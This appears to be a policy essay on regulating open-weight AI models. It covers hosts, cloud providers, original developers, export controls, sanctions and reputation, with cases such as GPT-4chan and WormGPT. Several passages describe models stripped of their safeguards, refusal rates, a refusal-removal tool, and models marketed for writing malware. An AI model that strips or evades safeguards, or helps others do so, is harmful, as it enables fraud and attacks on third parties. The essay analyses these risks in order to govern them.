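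American law protects hosts more. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act bars most civil claims that treat an online service as the publisher of what its users post, even after someone has complained. Federal criminal law and intellectual property are exceptions. Copyright has its own system of notices and removal, so a copyright owner has more power over an American host than the pensioner cheated by a fraudster who used the student's model. Since May 2026 the Take It Down Act has also required platforms to remove intimate images, but not the models that make them, within 48 hours of a valid request from the person depicted.

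Some proposals would restrict models based on where they come from instead of what they do. A bill that Senator Josh Hawley introduced in January 2025 would ban imports of AI technology developed in China, with penalties that include prison. An American company that distributes Chinese weights would be an obvious target. Origin is easier to check than dangerousness, so hosts could fairly easily apply such a ban to original models. Hobbyists' modified copies would be harder to classify, because a single copy may blend Chinese and American models. A ban would also remove many models that nobody has misused, including GLM-5.2, which Hugging Face used to investigate its own break-in.

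Australia has gone furthest in writing duties for model hosts. Its online safety regulator, eSafety (2024), registered an industry standard that applies to services based anywhere, so far as they serve users in Australia. The duties eSafety (2026) lists for a "model distribution platform" include enforcing rules against abuse and terrorist material and answering users' reports promptly. Platforms must also do more than wait for a notice about child-abuse material, by running systems to disrupt and deter people who use the service to share it.

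Australian rules have already led Hugging Face to revise its terms for all account holders. The company made the change after the regulator, eSafety, compared hosts to app stores, called them "gatekeepers" of powerful models, and raised concerns about the company's compliance. The regulator could threaten a penalty of up to AUD 49.5 million, according to Digital Policy Alert's *eSafety Commissioner issued enforcement action against technology company*. No Australian authority could have obtained the same commitment from thousands of scattered uploaders.

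### Hugging Face's enforcement record

Hugging Face has enforced its rules unevenly. In July 2025 the news site Transformer found dozens of models on the platform made to produce pornographic images of female celebrities, including one with the likeness of a teenage actress. Hugging Face's rules already banned sexual content made without consent. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that the company removed some of the models after receiving a list of links, but left others up and did not ban the most prolific uploaders. A spokesperson asked people to report such material.

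The same pattern appeared with hacking models. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that more than 6,500 models on the platform had tags in July 2026 indicating that someone had removed their safeguards. In early October the company took down a modified version of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. In November the same uploader still offered a similar version, without those words in its name, to users who accepted certain conditions. Other uploaders openly marketed models for attacks, and one described tests in which its model wrote working ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one such model and not the rest.

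Hugging Face can act fast. On 24 November 2026 the security firm JFrog found an account publishing fake models that stole passwords from anyone who loaded them. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories that day, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). Two days later a researcher scanned all 3.27 million public models and found five with hidden malicious code. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reports that people had downloaded these models 2,428 times before Hugging Face disabled them.

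Kraakman's conditions help explain why Hugging Face treats malware differently from models stripped of their safeguards. Malware in a model file harms the company's own users, so it has reason to remove the file even if no law requires it. A scanner can also detect a hidden program without judging anyone's purpose. A model stripped of its safeguards works as its downloaders expect and harms other people, so the company has less reason of its own to remove it.

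### Counting the models and tracing their use

The best evidence on scale comes from *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), which looked for language models on Hugging Face that lack effective safeguards. Testing every model was infeasible because the platform held more than 700,000 in June 2024 and installing each takes at least ten minutes, or about 13 years of machine time in total.

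Lin and colleagues identified unsafeguarded models by tracing the models and data they were built from. A model's page often names both, so a model with no description is probably unsafeguarded if it was built from an unsafeguarded model and harmful data. They collected 17,104 candidates, mostly by searching for terms such as "uncensored", and linked them to one another and to 1,309 datasets. They labelled 1,218 models as uncensored and another 1,218 as safeguarded, then trained a program to use the links to extend those labels to other models. The program classed 11,598 of the candidates as uncensored.

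To check the result, the team asked each of 84 models from that group 55 harmful questions. These models answered without a recognisable refusal 69% of the time, compared with 23% for a group of safeguarded models. The team counted all 84 as confirmed.

About three-quarters of the 11,598 models are compressed copies, so the number of distinct models is far smaller. The count also includes general models that never had safeguards to remove, such as EleutherAI's GPT-Neo. The ten most downloaded models account for nearly half of all downloads in the study. Most of those ten are general models of this kind, which would remain even if a host deleted every copy that hobbyists had stripped of safeguards. For these reasons, and because the later figure of 6,500 counts tags, the difference between it and 11,598 does not show a decline.

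The number of new models in this group rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. About 17% of the group's 11,598 models carried the label "not for all audiences", which warns visitors but leaves the files available. Other hosts copy popular models from Hugging Face, and Lin and colleagues found a third of the group on at least one of five other platforms. A model removed from one host may therefore need to be removed from others too.

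The study then traced who used the models. Of the 52 websites it found, 37 offered sexual role-play and ten offered help with hacking or malicious code, with some overlap. The researchers also searched 16,106 posts on three underground forums and found 32 that involved these models. Twenty advertised applications built on them, and the rest mostly shared instructions for building such applications. This is firm evidence that criminals use freely published models, but weaker evidence of how much crime results, since the researchers counted services and advertisements rather than victims, and sexual role-play between adults and a chatbot is often legal.

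Lin and colleagues want hosts to search for uncensored models themselves instead of waiting for reports. Their program was right about 99% of the time on labelled models, but half of those models were uncensored, a higher share than in a host's catalogue. Suppose 15,000 of 3 million models lack safeguards, and the program catches 99% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It would flag about 14,850 models correctly and 29,850 wrongly, so two out of three flags would be mistakes. A host could use such a program to choose which models its staff should look at, but not to delete models automatically.

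### An unrestricted tool or one built for attacks

Even with a perfect detector, a host would still have to decide which models to remove. Hugging Face's policy, as reproduced by ConductAtlas, restricts content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices". Removing a model's refusals makes it more useful for hacking, but its author may have designed it to stop refusing questions about medicine or fiction.

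Experts disagree about sharing such models openly. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that an open collection of them is "a natural magnet for the bad guys". Woodward accepts that capable criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but sees a difference between that and offering finished models to everyone. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a widely used tool for removing safeguards, replies that the process only "turns a model into an answering machine" and does not determine what the user will ask. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped explain how models refuse requests, said he felt "a bit torn".

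Woodward has the better argument about hosts. Weidmann is right that a stripped model has many innocent users, but a host can justify no longer advertising the model even if most of its users are innocent. Delisting or gating it would delay them by a few minutes. The case for outright removal is weaker, particularly when the original model has weak safeguards and remains available.

The code-sharing site GitHub offers one way to decide which models to remove. When it reviews a synthetic-media or AI tool, it considers how the developers configured and marketed it, what the documentation explains, which sites it links to and what support the developers offer. Its separate malware rules ban content that directly supports unlawful attacks but allow tools with a "dual-use purpose". Under this approach, a host would remove a model advertised for ransomware but keep a general-purpose one. This would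 justify Hugging Face's October removal, and would also require the company to remove several models that it kept.

As with purpose-based offences, uploaders can respond by rewriting the description. The model from October and the similar one that stayed up came from the same person and the same base model, and differed most visibly in name. Such models' capabilities depend mainly on the base model. Stokel-Walker reports that Anthropic found GLM-5.3 could write working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts, and that in separate tests it complied with every harmful request once its safeguards were gone.

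A host could therefore set its rules according to the base model's tested abilities. It would leave stripped copies of a weak model freely available. If the base model can break into real systems, the host would require uploaders of stripped copies to identify themselves and would restrict who can download them. Moderators would not have to guess anyone's motives, and one set of tests could cover hundreds of copies. The host would still need to know which base model a copy came from, and uploaders could avoid the rule by not naming it.

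## The case for acting through computing power and original developers

A host can act only once someone has a file to upload. By then an original developer has trained the base model, usually on many specialised chips. Some people would therefore put the main controls on chips and original developers, before any hobbyist is involved. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce these risks if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. Few companies supply the chips or train base models, and most of those that do have revenue to lose.

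### What a cloud provider could do

Most people who need many chips rent them from a cloud provider such as Amazon or Microsoft. A provider could check customers' identities, report very large training runs to a government, and refuse service to customers it has reason to distrust. Its billing records show how many chips a customer used and for how long, so it can notice a large run without reading anyone's files. For example, 1,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 operations a second will perform about 10^24 operations in a month of constant use.

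In January 2024 the Commerce Department (2024) proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Commerce Department Proposes KYC AI Rules for IaaS* (2024), providers would also have to report transactions that could allow foreigners to train certain large AI models. The US Chamber of Commerce (2024) objected that programmes to deter abuse would work better than identity checks. The rule was still a proposal in March 2025, according to *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) in AGORA, a database of AI laws. By then President Trump had revoked Executive Order 14110, one of the two orders on which the proposal was based.

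Congress has considered narrower measures. On 12 January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department require licences for using controlled chips over the internet, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee, and the advocacy group FDD Action was still endorsing it in June in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026). That month two members of the House introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let providers report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

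The Commerce Department has since acted under its existing powers. Its export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, as Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows that position. Suppliers now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or any country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that the threshold applies across linked data centres, so operators can't avoid it by splitting a customer's work between them. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have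 90 days to obtain a licence. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt, according to Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026).

The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance". Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates 790 million units with roughly 50,000 high-end chips, so 12 million is about 760 chips. In a year, 760 chips at the speed given above would perform just under 10^25 operations, close to the point at which the EU AI Act presumes systemic risk. The American rule therefore targets companies that train or run large models, and a hobbyist would not reach the threshold.

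### Seventy-five minutes and 8,000 years

A common estimate of the computing power needed to train a language model is:

training operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

Tokens are the words and word fragments in the training text. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

Suppose a hobbyist modifies a model with 30 billion parameters on 10 million tokens, about as much text as 75 long novels. This takes 6 × (30 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^6), or 1.8 × 10^18 operations. One data-centre chip running at 4 × 10^14 operations a second would finish in 75 minutes. If the chip rents for $3 an hour, the job would cost less than $4.

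| Job | Operations | Time on one chip | Chips needed to finish in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hobbyist's modification | 1.8 × 10^18 | 75 minutes | 1 |
| Training at the EU's indicative threshold for a general-purpose model | 10^23 | About 8 years | About 32 |
| Training at the EU's presumption of systemic risk | 10^25 | About 800 years | About 3,200 |
| Training at the California and New York threshold | 10^26 | About 8,000 years | About 32,000 |

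A provider could hardly overlook a customer who rents 32,000 chips for three months. But a rule that made providers report every 75-minute job would cover almost all of their AI customers. A provider can't tell from chip hours whether a customer taught a model Welsh or removed its safeguards, and could find out only by inspecting private files. The hobbyist could also avoid the provider by using a home graphics card, which at 10^14 operations a second would finish the same job in five hours, provided the model fits in its memory.

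Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, criticises the EU's test for modified models on the same grounds. Regulators can use reporting rules to detect the original developers of frontier models. If the threshold were near 10^23 operations, they could also detect universities and nonprofits that train smaller models on rented chips, but not those that own their chips. They would still miss nearly everyone who modifies a model.

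Identity checks could help a little more because they don't depend on the size of the computing job. If police already suspected someone of publishing an illegal model, a provider's records might show that the person had rented a machine shortly before the model's release. But the 2024 proposal covered only foreign customers of American providers, and police would have to know which provider to ask.

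### When running the model takes rented hardware

Cloud providers have more influence when a model is too big for a home computer. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026). At one byte per parameter, its weights fill 2.8 terabytes. A home graphics card with 32 gigabytes of memory could hold about 1% of them, and holding all of them would take 35 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes each. Most people who want to use K3, or a copy without its safeguards, must therefore rent machines or pay a service that runs the model for them.

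Modifying K3 also requires rented machines. For 10 million tokens, the formula gives about 1.7 × 10^20 operations, or three hours and twenty minutes on 35 chips. This estimate is probably too high, because models of this size typically use only some of their parameters for each token, but the weights still have to fit in memory. No plausible reporting threshold would be low enough to cover this job. An identity check would at least record who rented the chips, which is more than the authorities know about someone who modifies a small model at home.

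A provider that rents out bare machines doesn't normally know which model a customer runs, and a copy of K3 without safeguards uses the same hardware as the original. The provider could more easily refuse service to businesses that advertise access to such copies. Even this leverage may not last, because as small models improve, more people will be able to run at home what now requires a data centre. Gomes cites an estimate that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024.

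Gomes would build controls into chips. A chip could log training runs and limit large jobs unless it received attestation (cryptographic evidence of what it was running). The controls would apply to people who own their chips as well as those who rent them. Gomes acknowledges that older hardware and civil liberties pose problems. To catch the hobbyist's modification, the chips would have to log jobs as short as 75 minutes, and someone would have to judge millions of them.

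### Who should answer for modifications

If monitoring computing power mostly identifies original developers, a government could make those developers responsible for what others do to their models. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, Centre for the Governance of AI, 2025) compares this approach with regulating downstream developers directly.

A law could require people who modify models to test the result for new dangerous abilities and report any incidents. Modifiers are well placed to do this, since the original developer can't foresee every change. But downstream developers are numerous, spread across the world, and range from individuals to large corporations. Many don't know enough about the base model to judge the risk, and the cost of compliance is hardest on the smallest developers. Williams and colleagues would therefore limit any such duties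 to the modifiers most likely to raise risk to an unacceptable level.

Original developers are fewer than downstream developers and generally have more money and staff. A law could require them to build in safeguards and restrict some modifications. Original developers might respond by restricting too much, and if their safeguards failed, the regulator would have no direct power over the person who had bypassed them. Williams and colleagues still expect duties on original developers to be necessary. They would begin with voluntary guidance for both groups and add rules for downstream developers only where they can still increase risk to an unacceptable level.

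Open weights make the second set of duties harder to fulfil. A company that lets customers modify a model on its own servers can reject a harmful request, but one that publishes weights can only forbid harmful modifications in a licence, which an anonymous uploader will ignore. Before publishing, it can still choose what to train the model on, how hard its safeguards will be to undo, and whether to publish at all. If the model is dangerous enough, downstream developers will almost always meet Williams and colleagues' condition for regulating them. A government that followed Williams and colleagues' advice would then have to regulate many of the people whom fines don't deter.

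### How well safeguards withstand tampering

An original developer could best prepare for modification by making the model's safeguards permanent, but nobody knows how. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make harmful changes laborious. Filters that check requests and answers from outside the model do not help, because anyone who runs the model can switch them off.

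The most promising method is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, since someone who later modifies the model then has less dangerous knowledge to recover. Several teams have reduced models' knowledge of topics related to biological weapons this way. One team's filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, though it also discarded many harmless documents. Another team found that filtering did not work on gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

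Casper and colleagues report that filtering works better for whole fields of science than for simple tendencies such as refusing harmful requests. Its value against hacking is uncertain, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Filtering therefore looks most useful for biology, where punishing someone after an attack would achieve the least.

Tamper resistance also deters people whom fines do not, because it makes a release more expensive to prepare. The anonymous uploader in the earlier example had almost no preparation costs and faced an expected sanction of EUR 200. If better safeguards raised the cost of modification to EUR 3,000, the release would have to be worth more than EUR 3,200 to this person. The EUR 3,000 would apply even if nobody identified them or collected a fine. But the safeguards have to discourage everyone, because if one person pays the EUR 3,000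 and publishes the result, everyone else can download it for free.

Casper and colleagues also want developers to try tampering with a model before they release it, and to give limited access before publishing the weights. Limited access lets a developer find faults while it can still correct them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a closed model, after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have withdrawn its open-weight gpt-oss-120b in the same way, because people were downloading it from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month.

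### Mandatory testing before release

Anthropic (2026) proposed in July that all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, undergo mandatory testing before release for hacking risks, biological risks and alignment risks (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend). It welcomed industry proposals to exempt less capable models, including those from start-ups and academia. It denied ever seeking a ban on open weights, and argued that preventing American businesses from using open-weight models would not stop misuse, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

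Anthropic sells access to closed models and competes with companies that give theirs away. It also wants governments to stop large-scale distillation, which means training one model on another's output. The *Just Security* article supports mandatory testing but opposes this second demand, saying it would let American officials ban Chinese competitors based on unproven allegations. That criticism is fair for distillation but doesn't apply to the testing proposal, which would cover Anthropic's own models too. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* also separates the two issues. It opposes a ban on open models but argues that their developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks.

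The Just Security proposal would admit models to the American market only after they passed tests, and remove them if later tests found a flaw. Once weights are public, removal would affect mainly American companies that obey the law. Anthropic's argument against a ban applies equally to this part of the plan. Testing can reduce misuse only if it happens before the weights are published and developers have to keep the weights private when a model fails.

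A threshold based on capability could also burden hobbyists. It would exempt a student's modified copy of a weak model but might cover a modified copy of K3, which the student has no means of testing. It would be more practical to test the base model once, along with versions that the testers had deliberately modified, and to hold the original developer responsible for the results. Other people's modified versions would then need separate tests only if the changes had added substantial new abilities.

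Developers in countries without such a rule could still publish untested models. Anthropic accepts that testing would have to be global and include China. It thinks limited cooperation against AI-assisted biological weapons is possible because China would also benefit. China already requires developers to submit models to its internet regulator before offering them to the public. Those checks concern political and other content restrictions, but they show that the government can make companies wait for approval.

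### Controlling exports of weights and chips

Export controls can quickly stop access to a closed model, but they cannot disable copies of an open-weight model. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to make Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 available to any foreigner, including those living in the United States. According to Khawam, Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide. It restored them on 1 July.

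The United States has no control designed for open weights. A rule of January 2025 created an export category for model weights, but BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* describes it as covering only certain closed models. The government never enforced that rule and formally removed the category in November 2026. Another article in Just Security argues that controls on open models would force developers to check the identity of everyone who downloaded one, which would end open access while doing little about domestic misuse. Such controls would also revive the constitutional dispute over 1990s controls on encryption software.

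Controls on chips work at an earlier stage. Anthropic argues that China can't build more powerful models than the United States without American chips, so withholding them would also hamper the training of models beyond the reach of American law. The record so far is mixed. Gomes notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek produced its R1 model under severe export restrictions, and that smugglers moved at least $160 million of controlled Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. K3 scored near the top of industry benchmarks in July 2026. Stout concludes that the United States should abandon export controls that fail to achieve their aims. The controls may still have delayed Chinese models or made them more expensive, which helps if defenders use the time, but they can't affect a model that is already public.

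### The threat of sanctions on Moonshot AI

Unlike a penniless hobbyist, Moonshot AI has revenue and a known address, but it is in Beijing, where American courts have no practical power over it. The European Commission could fine it under the AI Act but would struggle to collect, as it would from a hobbyist abroad.

Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. In between, American officials accused it of training K3 on the output of Anthropic's Fable 5. Moonshot denied distilling any other model, and the AI researcher Nathan Lambert said the timing made it likely that Fable 5 had no impact on K3. On 21 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said of Chinese firms accused of distillation that "we have the ability to sanction them", as Semafor's *US could sanction top Chinese AI models* (2026) reports.

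Sanctions could forbid Americans to do business with Moonshot. The company would then lose customers and suppliers even if the Treasury never collected a dollar, so sanctions can hurt a foreign company that would ignore a fine. They would have little effect on a hobbyist abroad who has no American customers. They also wouldn't retrieve K3, which people could keep copying, much as people kept using the Tornado Cash software after the Treasury sanctioned it. Sanctions might persuade American hosts to remove the files. Lawfare mentions a separate proposal to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models.

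Moonshot published the weights six days after Bessent threatened sanctions. This is only weak evidence that sanctions can't deter publication, because the threat concerned alleged copying. Keeping the weights private would not have answered that accusation, so Moonshot had no reason to expect better treatment for doing so. To deter publication, officials would have to specify which models were too dangerous to release and spare developers who withheld them.

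The Chinese government has more direct power over Moonshot than the Treasury does. Beijing could order Moonshot to keep its next model private and punish its managers if they disobeyed. Semafor also cites a *Financial Times* report that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to technology from some of China's leading AI laboratories. But both governments were trying to protect their own technology, and a restriction adopted for that reason might not cover the models most useful to criminals.

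## The case for relying on reputation and professional rules

Sanctions would hurt Moonshot by cutting it off from customers and suppliers. Releasers without revenue depend on other people too. University researchers need an employer, grants, approval from ethics boards and conferences that accept their papers. Hobbyists may spend months on a model mainly so that other hobbyists will admire it. These people and institutions can withdraw their support without going to court, and losing it can hurt a releaser who has no money.

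The earlier formula for the expected sanction can include standing:

expected sanction = p × min(F, W) + r × S

S is what a person would pay to keep their standing with a group, and r is the chance that the group learns who published the model and turns against them. The named hobbyist faced an expected fine of EUR 2,000. If they would pay EUR 6,000 to keep their peers' respect and have an even chance of losing it, that adds EUR 3,000, for a total expected loss of EUR 5,000. For someone who publishes under their own name, r can be much higher than p, because they announce the release to the people who will judge it, whereas a regulator has to build a case.

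An anonymous uploader has only a pseudonym to lose. If a pseudonym with years of popular uploads is worth EUR 300 to its owner, a 50% chance of losing it adds EUR 150 to an expected fine of EUR 200. A new pseudonym is worth nothing, so the risk of losing it adds no deterrent. A host could make established pseudonyms more valuable by keeping new accounts out of its search results for a few months.

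The formula assumes that the group disapproves. If it applauds the release, the releaser gains standing, which is a further reason to publish.

### The University of Minnesota and the Linux kernel

The clearest example of an institutional sanction comes from ordinary software. Anyone can propose a change, called a patch, to the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, and maintainers review each patch before accepting it. In August 2020 researchers at the University of Minnesota used false names to submit deliberately flawed patches, to test whether reviewers would catch them. Lu (2021) apologised for the project in *Statement from UMN Computer Science & Engineering*, which reproduces a report on it by the Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board. According to the report, reviewers rejected three faulty patches and accepted a fourth, which was sound because the researchers had misunderstood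 the code.

A leading security conference accepted the researchers' paper that November. Outside academics complained to the conference within days, and the university published a clarification in December, but the paper stayed on the programme. In April 2021 the group sent more poor-quality patches. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, suspected another trick and on 20 April asked his colleagues to reject everything from the university. The computer science department suspended the research the next day, according to the University of Minnesota's *Statement from CS&E on Linux Kernel research* (2021). The researchers withdrew the paper on 26 April.

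Five months of criticism had produced a clarification, but the ban and the publicity around it ended the project within a week, without a fine. The researchers had based several papers on finding bugs in the kernel. The ban also affected colleagues who had nothing to do with the project, which gave the university its own reason to act. Phoronix's *University of Minnesota Linux "Hypocrite Commit" Researchers Publish Open Letter* quotes the researchers' promise to "work hard to regain your trust". According to It's FOSS, Kroah-Hartman replied that regaining trust depended on specific actions the Linux Foundation had already set out. The advisory board wanted an experienced developer at the university to check patches before anyone submitted them.

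Kroah-Hartman could impose the sanction quickly partly because he didn't have to prove his suspicion first, and it seems to have been wrong. The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) says the group sent the April patches in good faith. Developers then rechecked 435 earlier contributions linked to the researchers and the university, and found 349 correct and 39 in need of repair. In the comments under LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), one reader objected that Kroah-Hartman had acted alone and left other maintainers with the extra work. Another noted that a saboteur who never published a paper would probably have escaped notice.

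The university's ethics board was a weaker check than the maintainers. It appears to have exempted the project from review in December 2020, after the conference had accepted the paper. American ethics boards exist mainly to protect the people researchers study. A group that trains a model on public text and publishes the weights may have no human subjects, so a board could clear the project without considering how others might use the model. A university that wanted a check on misuse would have to create one, perhaps by appointing someone to review models before release, as the advisory board recommended for patches.

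Funders could require the same check as a condition of a grant. The kernel developer Ted Ts'o commented at LWN that the US National Science Foundation had funded the Minnesota project, and that the university might have to repay the money if it admitted breaking the rules on human subjects. The risk of losing future grants can also deter researchers who have no savings.

### The model trained on 4chan posts

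Independent researchers have fewer institutions to answer to. In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a popular YouTube channel, trained EleutherAI's GPT-J on posts from a 4chan board known for racist and other hateful messages. According to The Gradient (2022), his bots wrote more than 30,000 posts on the board in a few days while posing as people. On 3 June he released a video about the experiment and put the model, GPT-4chan, on Hugging Face.

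Critics objected on the model's page. KCramer asked in *Decision to Post* why Kilcher had let the bots post unfiltered. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, replied there that the posting was "pretty bad and inappropriate", but that the model could help researchers study hateful text. The company had therefore kept it available on condition that its page and the video carried clear warnings, and had switched off the feature that let visitors try it in a browser. It soon rushed out a gating feature and applied it to the model, then disabled access altogether. By then people had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times and several had posted copies elsewhere.

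On 21 June Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford University circulated a statement condemning the deployment of GPT-4chan. Hundreds of AI researchers and developers signed it. They accepted that there could be good reasons to train a model on 4chan posts, but objected to deploying the bots. Hugging Face had already disabled the model, so the statement could do little except discourage others from deploying similar bots.

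It had no visible effect on Kilcher's career. He was already chief technology officer of DeepJudge, a legal search company, and still held that job in June 2024, when the company raised $10.7 million, according to Venture Kick's *DeepJudge secures USD 10.7M in oversubscribed Seed round to revolutionize legal search* (2024). Bloomberg Law's *DeepJudge Raises $41 Million to Bolster Legal Research Platform* (2025) reports a larger investment the following year. Hugging Face disabled the model but left Kilcher's account open. He may have lost invitations or job offers that nobody heard about, but someone deciding whether to publish something similar would see that his career had gone well.

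Kilcher's audience also liked the project. His video about it became the fifth most viewed on his channel, and The Gradient found the response there mostly positive. Kilcher called the experiment a prank and said nobody had shown a concrete harm that older models could not have caused. In *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?*, Analytics India Magazine wrote that a letter against one independent researcher seemed like "unnecessary pitchfork behaviour".

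One of the first critics, the safety researcher Lauren Oakden-Rayner, received transphobic and other hateful messages, which Kilcher condemned. Peer pressure relies on people willing to criticise in public, and in this case doing so may have harmed the critic more than the releaser.

### WormGPT

A pseudonym protects a releaser's reputation only until someone connects it to a real name. WormGPT, a tool for writing malware and phishing emails, ran on GPT-J, as Kilcher's model did. Its maker sold access on a hacking forum under the name "Last". Krebs on Security (2023) traced his old nicknames to his social media accounts and identified him as Rafael Morais, a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer. Morais told the site, "I don't do this for money," but also said that about 200 customers had paid for the service.

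WormGPT closed on 8 August 2023, the day the article appeared, according to Hackread's *WormGPT Makes a Comeback Using Jailbroken Grok and Mixtral Models*. SOCRadar, a security company, says that more than a hundred outlets had covered the tool and that its maker posted on the forum to distance himself from how people used it.

The timing suggests that being named mattered, but Morais had started to retreat earlier. He told Krebs on Security that he hoped to return to legitimate security work and had already blocked requests about ransomware and financial crime. In July, someone posting on the service's channel had complained that the press portrayed it unfairly. But late that month he was still telling forum users that WormGPT could write malware that most antivirus programs would miss. He may have closed the service because he wanted security professionals to respect him, or because the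 police now knew his name. If the second explanation is right, legal risk deterred him, and the journalist's role was to identify him.

WormGPT is also an imperfect comparison for releasers without revenue, because it had paying customers and its maker could shut it down. If he had published the weights, closing his account would have left every copy in use. Even so, SOCRadar reports that a seller was advertising a substitute for ten dollars the day after the shutdown. TechRepublic's *Two WormGPT Clones That Use Grok and Mixtral Found in Underground Forum* describes later products that reused the name.

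### Whose disapproval matters

Disapproval changed behaviour most clearly at Minnesota, where the researchers were identifiable and needed the kernel developers' cooperation. Morais was identifiable by the end and said he wanted a future among security professionals, many of whom regarded his product as a menace. Kilcher was identifiable from the start, but his viewers approved of the project, and the researchers who signed the statement controlled little that he needed. Reputation therefore seems to restrain releasers when they are identifiable and value the group that disapproves.

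Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote the widely used tool for removing safeguards, meets only the first half of that condition. He works under his own name and defends the tool to journalists. But its users have reason to thank him, and criticism from safety researchers may count in his favour with anyone who regards refusals as censorship. Experts are not united against him either, since Woodward objects to sharing such models openly but Arditi is torn. A conference ban or a complaint to a university would affect someone who writes such a tool only if they wanted to publish papers or worked at a university.

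The companies that train base models have not agreed on a standard for releasing them either. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) note in *Beyond the Binary* that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. A hobbyist criticised for publishing a modified copy can reasonably ask why the original developer escaped the same criticism.

### Model cards, use policies and badges

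Host companies could make reputation more systematic. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that begins with the model card, the page on which a releaser describes a model. Releasers would have to say which models and data theirs came from, how they trained it to behave, and how it responded to realistic attempts at misuse. A standard acceptable use policy would list forbidden uses, and a new kind of licence would make that policy legally binding.

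Chae and colleagues accept that licensors will struggle to detect violations or win lawsuits, so they add four informal kinds of enforcement:

- Hosts would make downloaders acknowledge the safety information first.
- Users would report obvious violations through a structured process.
- Developers would earn reputation scores, safety badges and more prominent listings.
- Hosts would restrict, delist or remove models repeatedly linked to documented misuse.

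The evidence comes from the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026. Nearly all had a model card and 85% stated a licence, but only 106 (21%) had an acceptable use policy. About 61% used permissive open-source licences such as Apache 2.0, whose broad rights conflict with any separate list of forbidden uses. For example, Alibaba publishes a usage policy for its Qwen models, but the model cards don't mention it and the licences, mostly Apache 2.0, allow what it forbids.

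Chae and colleagues also counted safety-related keywords in each card and found that downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in the counts. Keyword counts are a crude measure of care, since a vague disclaimer can contain many keywords. Still, the result suggests that users do not currently reward releasers for documenting risks, and downloads are one of the main signs of success that a hobbyist sees. Badges and better placement in search results are meant to provide that reward.

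The survey shows a gap in documentation, but not that filling it would prevent harm. Chae and colleagues say that measuring the effect on misuse is still an open problem, and suggest comparing misuse rates across models with more and less complete documentation. They also concede that developers may report selectively to look good. The most downloaded models are a poor sample of the releases that worry enforcers most, because a harmful adapter can do damage with few downloads. Someone who strips a model's safeguards could honestly state on the new card that the model refuses nothing, which would attract the users they want.

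### Rewarding careful releases

A fine cannot take more than a person owns, but a reward can be larger than that. Suppose that publishing a model is worth EUR 3,000 to the named hobbyist. Publishing it carelessly carries an expected fine of EUR 2,000, which leaves EUR 1,000. Testing the model and releasing it in stages would avoid the fine but cost EUR 2,500 in time and rented machines, which leaves EUR 500. A grant of EUR 600 towards testing would raise that to EUR 1,100 and make the careful release more attractive, whereas raising the maximum fine would change nothing. The funder would have to check that the tests took place.

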